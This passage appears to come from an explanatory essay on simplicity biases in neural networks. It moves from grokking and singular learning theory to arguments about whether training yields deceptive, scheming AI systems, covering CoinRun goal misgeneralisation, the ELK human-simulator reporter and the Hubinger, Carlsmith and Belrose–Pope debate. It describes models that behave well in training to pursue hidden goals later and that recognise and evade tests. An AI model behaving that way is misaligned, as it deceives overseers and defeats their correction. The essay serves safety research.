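Work from 2026 mostly confirms that weight size matters. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares rules for updating the weights. With several of these rules, networks fit the training pairs but did not generalise within 15,000 epochs. These networks kept a large amount of weight in directions that did not affect the training answers, which weight decay would normally remove. In nine configurations, the amount of this weight separated the networks that generalised from those that did not, with no overlap. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that networks generalised at nearly the same total weight size across a tenfold range of learning rates, although the time they took varied sevenfold.

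*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) derives the delay from the ratio between the weight sizes of the memorising and general solutions. Modular multiplication took about 3.5 times as long to generalise as addition with a modulus of 97, and its memorising solution had larger weights, as the formula requires. This also counts against equating weight size with description length, because a table of products needed larger weights than a table of sums despite taking about as many bits.

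Other researchers doubt that weight size is the cause. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites an experiment in which networks grokked modular addition without weight decay while their weights grew. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) argues that weight decay helps mainly by preventing rounding errors and by stopping the network from lowering its loss just by scaling up its existing answers. Varma and colleagues had already conceded that their account is incomplete because grokking can occur without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent has some other tendency with a similar effect.

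Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, go further and claim to refute the role of weight decay. They trained a "teacher" network that grokked addition modulo 113. They then trained "student" networks on addition modulo 107, rewarding them for matching the teacher's output probabilities as well as for correct answers. The students generalised without weight decay, even as their weights grew, and from only 20% of the pairs, which the researchers consider below the critical size.

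The experiment does not show this about ordinary training, because the teacher already had the general rule and its outputs gave the students information that the labelled pairs lacked. With neither a teacher nor weight decay, the networks did not generalise within 15,000 steps. Also, 20% of the pairs is about 2,300, and some of Varma and colleagues' networks generalised without a teacher from fewer pairs, between 1,500 and 2,050.

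### No cheap rule in between

Memorising the training pairs differs from the shortcuts in the earlier cases because an ordinary test exposes it. Modular addition therefore shows a network moving from overfitting to a rule that generalises, but not choosing between two rules that both generalise to examples similar to the training data.

There are also few solutions between the table and the general rule. Varma and colleagues state that their explanation relies on there being no intermediate circuits. One partial rule they mention is a table that uses the fact that a + b equals b + a. With 30% of the pairs used for training, this shrinks the table from about 26,000 bits to 22,000 and gives the right answer for roughly 30% of the unseen pairs. This partial rule is still long and usually wrong on unseen pairs, whereas a rule that identifies a cow by its background is short and accurate.

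Ordinary addition would be a short, partly correct rule for a learner that reads its inputs as numbers. The rule "a+b" takes 24 bits in Python and is right for the half of the pairs whose sum is below 113. If the training set also includes the other half, about 15 pairs are enough to offset the full rule's extra length. But if the designers train only on sums below 113, both rules fit perfectly, and a learner that ranks programs by length will choose ordinary addition and fail on every sum of 113 or more. The same preference for short programs produces the intended rule from one training set and a shortcut from the other. Extending the modular addition result to other cases, such as the goals a trained system will have, therefore requires showing that no rule like "a+b" is available there.

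### Whatever lowers the loss soonest

*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a write-up of research done in 2023, gives a different account of what training favours. Gradient descent takes steps that lower the loss immediately, and adding to a useful mechanism is easier than starting again. Trained networks should therefore be collections of shallow mechanisms that each helped as soon as they appeared, even if a simpler unified algorithm exists.

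Suppose an algorithm has 20 parameters, each with two possible values. If the parameters form two groups of 10 and each group lowers the loss by itself, trial and error needs at most 2 × 2^10, or about 2,000, attempts to find them. If the algorithm is useless until all 20 are right, it needs up to about a million. Even an indivisible algorithm with only 15 parameters needs up to about 33,000. A longer algorithm can therefore be easier to find than a shorter one if its parts are useful separately.

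The researchers predicted that networks would learn two solutions to a task if both were about equally complex. They made images that combined a handwritten digit with one of a set of patterns, so that either the digit or the pattern identified the label. They adjusted the two to be about equally hard to learn. The network learned both at similar rates, and its loss using both was about a tenth of its loss using only one.

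However, a sound simplicity prior could give the same result. The researchers illustrate the drop in loss with two mechanisms that each recognise 90% of the images and guess among ten labels on the rest. With one mechanism, encoding each label takes 0.33 bits on average, and with both it takes 0.03 if their failures are independent. Over 60,000 images, the size of MNIST's training set, the second mechanism saves about 18,000 bits. A learner that minimised description length would keep both unless describing the second took more bits than that. Separating the two accounts would require a short algorithm that helps only when complete, competing with a longer one made of separately useful parts.

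The general rule for modular addition comes in parts, so it is not that test either. Each dial gives some information about the answer before the others exist. When the researchers trained their own networks on modular addition, the dials formed in sequence, but often in pairs or triples. They acknowledge that a purely greedy search should find them one at a time.

### A complexity measure that is not program length

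Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, starts from Bayes' rule and asks which weights a Bayesian learner would end up with. It applies to models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function, as in neural networks. With n examples, it compares regions of weight space by approximately

n × (loss per example) + λ ln n

and the region with the lowest total is the most probable. The second term does the work that a rule's length does in the description-length formula. The number λ, the learning coefficient, measures how quickly the supply of good weights runs out as one demands a lower loss. Each halving of the loss above the minimum leaves about 2^λ times fewer settings.

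A solution that tolerates changes to its weights has a low λ even if a program for it would be long. Joar Skalse bases an objection on this in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. He describes a model with 15 weights that fits fourth-degree polynomials, in which the coefficients of higher powers are products of more weights. He argues that, given one data point, the theory favours a high-degree curve over a simpler one that fits equally well, because the high-degree curve leaves the weights more freedom. He concludes that the theory cannot explain why neural networks generalise from little data unless one also assumes that their weights favour simple functions, as the experiments with random weights suggest. He thinks that assumption makes the rest of the theory unnecessary for explaining this generalisation.

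Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, replied below the post. He was unsure whether λ behaves as claimed in this example, but agreed that one can build such a model. He argued that λ was never meant to measure program length. Kolmogorov complexity measures the information needed to specify a program from scratch, while λ measures the information needed to refine weights that are already almost right, so λ depends on the model as well as the function. He thought the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more weights than examples can generalise at all, but does not explain why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. He accepted that popular accounts of the theory had given readers the wrong impression on this point.

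Skalse agreed that his polynomials were a pathological case, that λ almost certainly correlates with simplicity in real networks, and that the theory may help explain sudden changes such as grokking. By the end, the two disagreed little about the mathematics. For shortcuts, this means that proving Bayesian learning favours low λ does not prove that it favours short rules.

Another participant thought the larger problem was the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. Their example was modular addition, where networks that could learn the general rule sometimes memorise instead. Skalse asked whether they do so more often than the theory predicts. We can estimate what a prior based on description length predicts. Even if the general rule takes 7,000 bits to describe, training on 30% of the pairs gives odds of about 2^19,000 to one in its favour, against all the functions combined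 that memorise the training answers and are arbitrary elsewhere. We would never see a learner that sampled from this posterior memorise. But Nanda and colleagues' main network relied on memorised answers for thousands of epochs, and the one trained on 10% of the sums modulo 401 never stopped relying on them.

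## Simplicity arguments about what goals a trained system will have

A system trained to act can also learn a rule that matches the intended one only under training conditions. Some AI safety researchers expect this to happen in advanced systems, and they use simplicity to predict which goals such systems will have. Nobody has built these systems yet, so the clearest experiments come from small agents that play video games.

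### A coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning to train agents on 100,000 levels, rewarding them only for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

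During training, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every level. The researchers didn't measure how long either rule is, but "go right" is almost certainly the shorter program because it doesn't have to recognise a coin from pixels. Langosco and colleagues mention another possible reason an agent might learn a substitute goal, which is that it can give more frequent feedback than the real one. An agent can move right at almost every step, but it reaches the coin only once per level.

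An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests the trained agent may simply have been better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. If the baseline figure applies to their agents, one that ignored the coin would have missed it in about 900 of the 100,000 levels and lost less than 1% of the reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. These agents needed far less contrary evidence than Shah and colleagues' networks, which kept using a feature that was wrong 5% of the time.

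Agents in a maze game studied by Langosco and colleagues gave up a shortcut less easily. They learned to go to the upper right corner, where the cheese always was during training. Agents trained with the cheese scattered over a region around that corner still relied on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, agents trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line, preferring colour to shape, as Scimeca and colleagues' networks did.

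### Answering as a person would

Anyone watching the game can see that the agent has missed the coin, but *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case in which people could not see the mistake. An AI system guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a given series of actions, and the system chooses actions whose forecast looks good to people. Some actions would tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after a thief has taken it. The predictor must somehow represent the tampering to forecast those pictures correctly.

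The aim is to train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can provide correct answers only for situations they understand, and at least two reporters would fit all those answers. A "direct translator" finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person. If the labellers make a mistake, the human simulator fits the data better because it copies the mistake.

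Designers can break part of this tie by asking people to tamper with the camera and then label the result truthfully. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer will get some of these cases wrong, but one that simulates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of will still fit the data. To rule out that second reporter, the designers would need correct labels for tricks that people do not understand. Christiano and colleagues consider using AI assistants to extend human understanding, but they argue that this could also fall short.

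Their discussion of length begins with an idea that favours the translator. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator only has to locate some concepts in the predictor. Suppose the questions involve k concepts, each concept takes t bits to locate, and a model of human reasoning takes H bits. The translator is then shorter if

k × t < H

Asking only about diamonds makes k smaller without changing H, so a reporter for a narrow range of questions is more likely to be a translator. But t depends on how the predictor represents the world. If it uses atoms or fields, a rule for finding the people in a room could be very long. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example is unrealistic, but they see no obvious limit on how complex translation could become.

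They reject any training strategy that could fail in even one plausible case, so they can reject a complexity penalty without claiming that the human simulator is actually simpler. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest on this problem, describes the hard case as one where translation can be very complex and the human's model is simpler than the predictor's. Designers who rely on a complexity penalty are therefore assuming, without evidence, that the intended rule is the shorter one.

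Measuring computation time instead of length might favour the translator, because it can reuse the predictor's work while the human simulator has to reason about the whole video for every question. Christiano and colleagues find this idea more promising, but it fails if the training questions need only easy reasoning. Another proposal rewards reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. But according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a human simulator could use that state as a source of random numbers to vary its answers without translating anything.

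Experiments with language models suggest that translation can be short. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". They then applied linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a network's internal activity. The probes usually recovered the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one, especially in the middle layers. However, the researchers knew the correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show how long translation would be for facts that people cannot check.

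### A goal that is short to specify

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argues in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that training will by default produce deceptive models, which behave well in training only so that they can pursue some other goal later. He compares this to a tie between colour and shape, where the outcome depends on which of the two rules training favours.

Hubinger assumes that the training conditions are so varied that a model must fully understand what the designers want in order to do well. He considers three kinds of model that would all behave perfectly in training:

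- An internally aligned model has the designers' goal written into it.
- A corrigibly aligned model has a pointer to whatever the designers want, and uses its knowledge of the world to work out what that is.
- A deceptively aligned model has some unrelated long-term goal and behaves well because this helps it get through training.

Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to specify a model's algorithm in its weights. He argues that all three models need the same world knowledge and planning ability, so only their goals differ in length. The internally aligned model needs a full description of what the designers want, and the corrigibly aligned one needs a correct pointer to it. The deceptive model can have the shortest possible long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins forever. The length of this goal doesn't increase as the designers' wishes become more complicated,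 so he concludes that the deceptive model will eventually be the simplest.

The deceptive model must also reason that good behaviour serves its goal, but Hubinger thinks this adds computation without lengthening the model's description. A preference for fast algorithms would therefore favour the honest models. He doubts that this would help much, because networks barely large enough to fit their training data often generalise badly. He takes this as evidence that short rules suit real data better than fast ones.

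This part of Hubinger's case assumes that training reaches much the same simple solution whatever path it takes. He leans towards that view and cites networks that eventually learn the exact rule for an arithmetic task. But some networks trained on modular addition kept their memorised answers to the end of training. He also argues that, if the path does matter, a model with imperfect goals can improve quickly when those goals become long-term, because it then has a reason to do whatever training rewards. This second argument is about which changes improve performance soonest, so it doesn't depend on the final rule being short.

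By assumption, no ordinary training example can distinguish the deceptive model from the honest ones. Designers could give a model fake opportunities to misbehave, and Hubinger expects this to expose some early deceptive models. He thinks more capable models would recognise the tests, and that penalising models for failing would mostly make them more cautious. Designers would then need evidence about a model's internal workings, and he considers better tools for obtaining it the most important task.

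### How large is the difference?

Hubinger says he does not know how many bits separate the deceptive model from an honest one. He thinks a modest change to training might overcome a difference of 10 bits, while 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different method.

The difference could be small even if the designers' wishes are very complicated. To behave perfectly in training, the deceptive model must be able to work out what the designers want. A corrigibly aligned model can use the same knowledge, so it needs only a pointer to it. If the model knows a million concepts, picking out the right one takes about 20 bits, however complex that concept is. Hubinger replies in effect that the right pointer is hard to specify because there are many slightly wrong ones. For example, a duckling that follows the first thing it sees will follow the wrong animal if a person raises it. But this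 shows only that the pointer has some length, which Hubinger doesn't estimate in the talk.

In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether models will behave well in training to gain power later, Carlsmith (2023) finds the simplicity argument unpersuasive, partly because the benefits of simplicity seem to him "quite small". But if two goals are otherwise tied, an advantage of only 20 bits favors the simpler one by about a million to one under a prior that halves with every extra bit.

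Training probably doesn't follow such a prior this closely. It sometimes keeps a memorised table of sums instead of a much shorter rule, so it is unlikely to select reliably between goals that differ by 20 bits. Changing the programming language used to measure length could also reverse a difference this small.

The simplicity argument therefore assumes that the intended goal is longer than some deceptive one by whatever measure training favours, and nobody has measured whether it is. The comparison with coloured shapes does not show this, because colour's strong signal may explain the preference for colour just as well as its short rule does.

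### Counting goals

Carlsmith puts more weight on what he calls the counting argument. A schemer can earn a high reward with almost any long-term goal, while a non-schemer needs a fairly specific one. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers that do well in training, so other things being equal we should expect to get a schemer. He also gives a looser version: there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless there is some reason to rule it out. He admits that this version is "not especially principled".

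Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, respond with an argument of the same form about overfitting. They describe a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. Around 10^430,000,000 functions answer all of them correctly, and almost none of these functions do well on new problems. Counting functions therefore predicts that the network will fail on new problems, but networks do generalise. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to prefer one. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. If the only options are that an event happens or that it doesn't, the principle gives any event a probability of one half.

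The example refutes counting arguments that give every function equal weight, but not those that give shorter functions more weight. A table of the 992 answers takes about 14,200 bits and the rule "a+b" takes only 24, so weighting by length favors the rule.

A commenter on the essay argues that counting and simplicity are two descriptions of the same thing. Suppose a model's goal is encoded in 20 bits, and every setting of those bits except one produces a schemer. By counting, the odds are about a million to one in favor of a schemer. Simplicity gives the same odds, because specifying the intended goal takes all 20 bits, while specifying "some goal or other" takes almost none.

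In the example, if only one goal in a thousand led to scheming, the advantage would fall from 20 bits to about 10. If a schemer also needed 10 more bits of machinery than an honest model, the odds would be about even. Both versions of the argument therefore need estimates of how many goals lead to scheming and how much extra machinery a schemer needs. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) includes the missing premise in its definition of such arguments, which apply only when there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. Defenders of the looser version accept this, but reply that someone who knew nothing about how networks learn would also have been right to take overfitting seriously.

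### Objections to simplicity

Belrose and Pope also criticise the simplicity argument itself for using "simple" ambiguously. If it means having a short description in a language that gives short codes to likely outcomes, then calling schemers simple just asserts that they are likely. This objection is sound, and it applies equally to anyone who calls the intended goal simple because networks usually learn it.

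They offer another parody, in which an overfitting network is simple because it can give the same answer to every problem outside the training set. This one is less successful, because the network would still have to store the 992 training answers, or contain both the rule for addition and a way to recognise the training problems. Either would take longer to describe than addition alone.

They then cite evidence about the biases of real networks. Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which they think would make the chains of reasoning behind scheming hard to learn. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. But a useful assistant must also reason in several steps, and must change its answer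 completely when someone adds "not" to a question. These biases may hinder scheming, but they also hinder much of what capable models already do, so they can't settle the question unless someone measures how much more they hinder scheming.

A more basic objection is that a network may not have a separate goal whose length one could compare. Belrose and Pope argue that training produces many habits suited to particular situations, and that a "goal" is a way of summarising the resulting behaviour. The coin experiment gives this some support. Langosco and colleagues' agents had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave the highest value to positions next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 trials. The two parts had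 learned different substitutes for the same reward, so it is unclear which substitute is the agent's goal. Hubinger calls his own division into knowledge, planning and goal a convenient picture, and doubts that real models will be so tidy.

### What successful generalisation shows

Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Much of their confidence comes from the success of deep learning. They argue that deep learning favours networks that generalise as people want, because otherwise it would have no economic value.

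Good generalisation requires both a learner biased toward simple functions and a task with a simple solution. The success of networks on ordinary tasks is evidence that these tasks have solutions that are simple for networks. It doesn't show that the goals designers intend for an advanced system are equally simple. It also doesn't rule out another simple rule that fits the same training data, as "go right" did in CoinRun. Belrose and Pope can extend the success of current networks to the goals of future ones only by assuming that the intended goal is simple enough to be learned over the alternatives, just as Hubinger must assume that it isn't.

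The commenters draw different lessons from the coin experiment. One points out that countless strange rules would have fit the few levels with a moved coin, yet agents trained on those levels mostly learned to seek the coin. On this view, a little varied data can be enough to teach the intended rule because the strange rules are more complicated. The same commenter notes that language models trained to follow instructions in English also follow them in other languages.

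The commenter who equates counting with simplicity replies that the coin agents were incapable of scheming. Moving the coin exposed an agent that had learned to go right, because going right no longer earned the reward. A capable schemer would collect the coin wherever the designers put it during training, whatever its goal. But the commenter accepts that if such scheming is impossible for other reasons, counting arguments are negligible evidence of danger.
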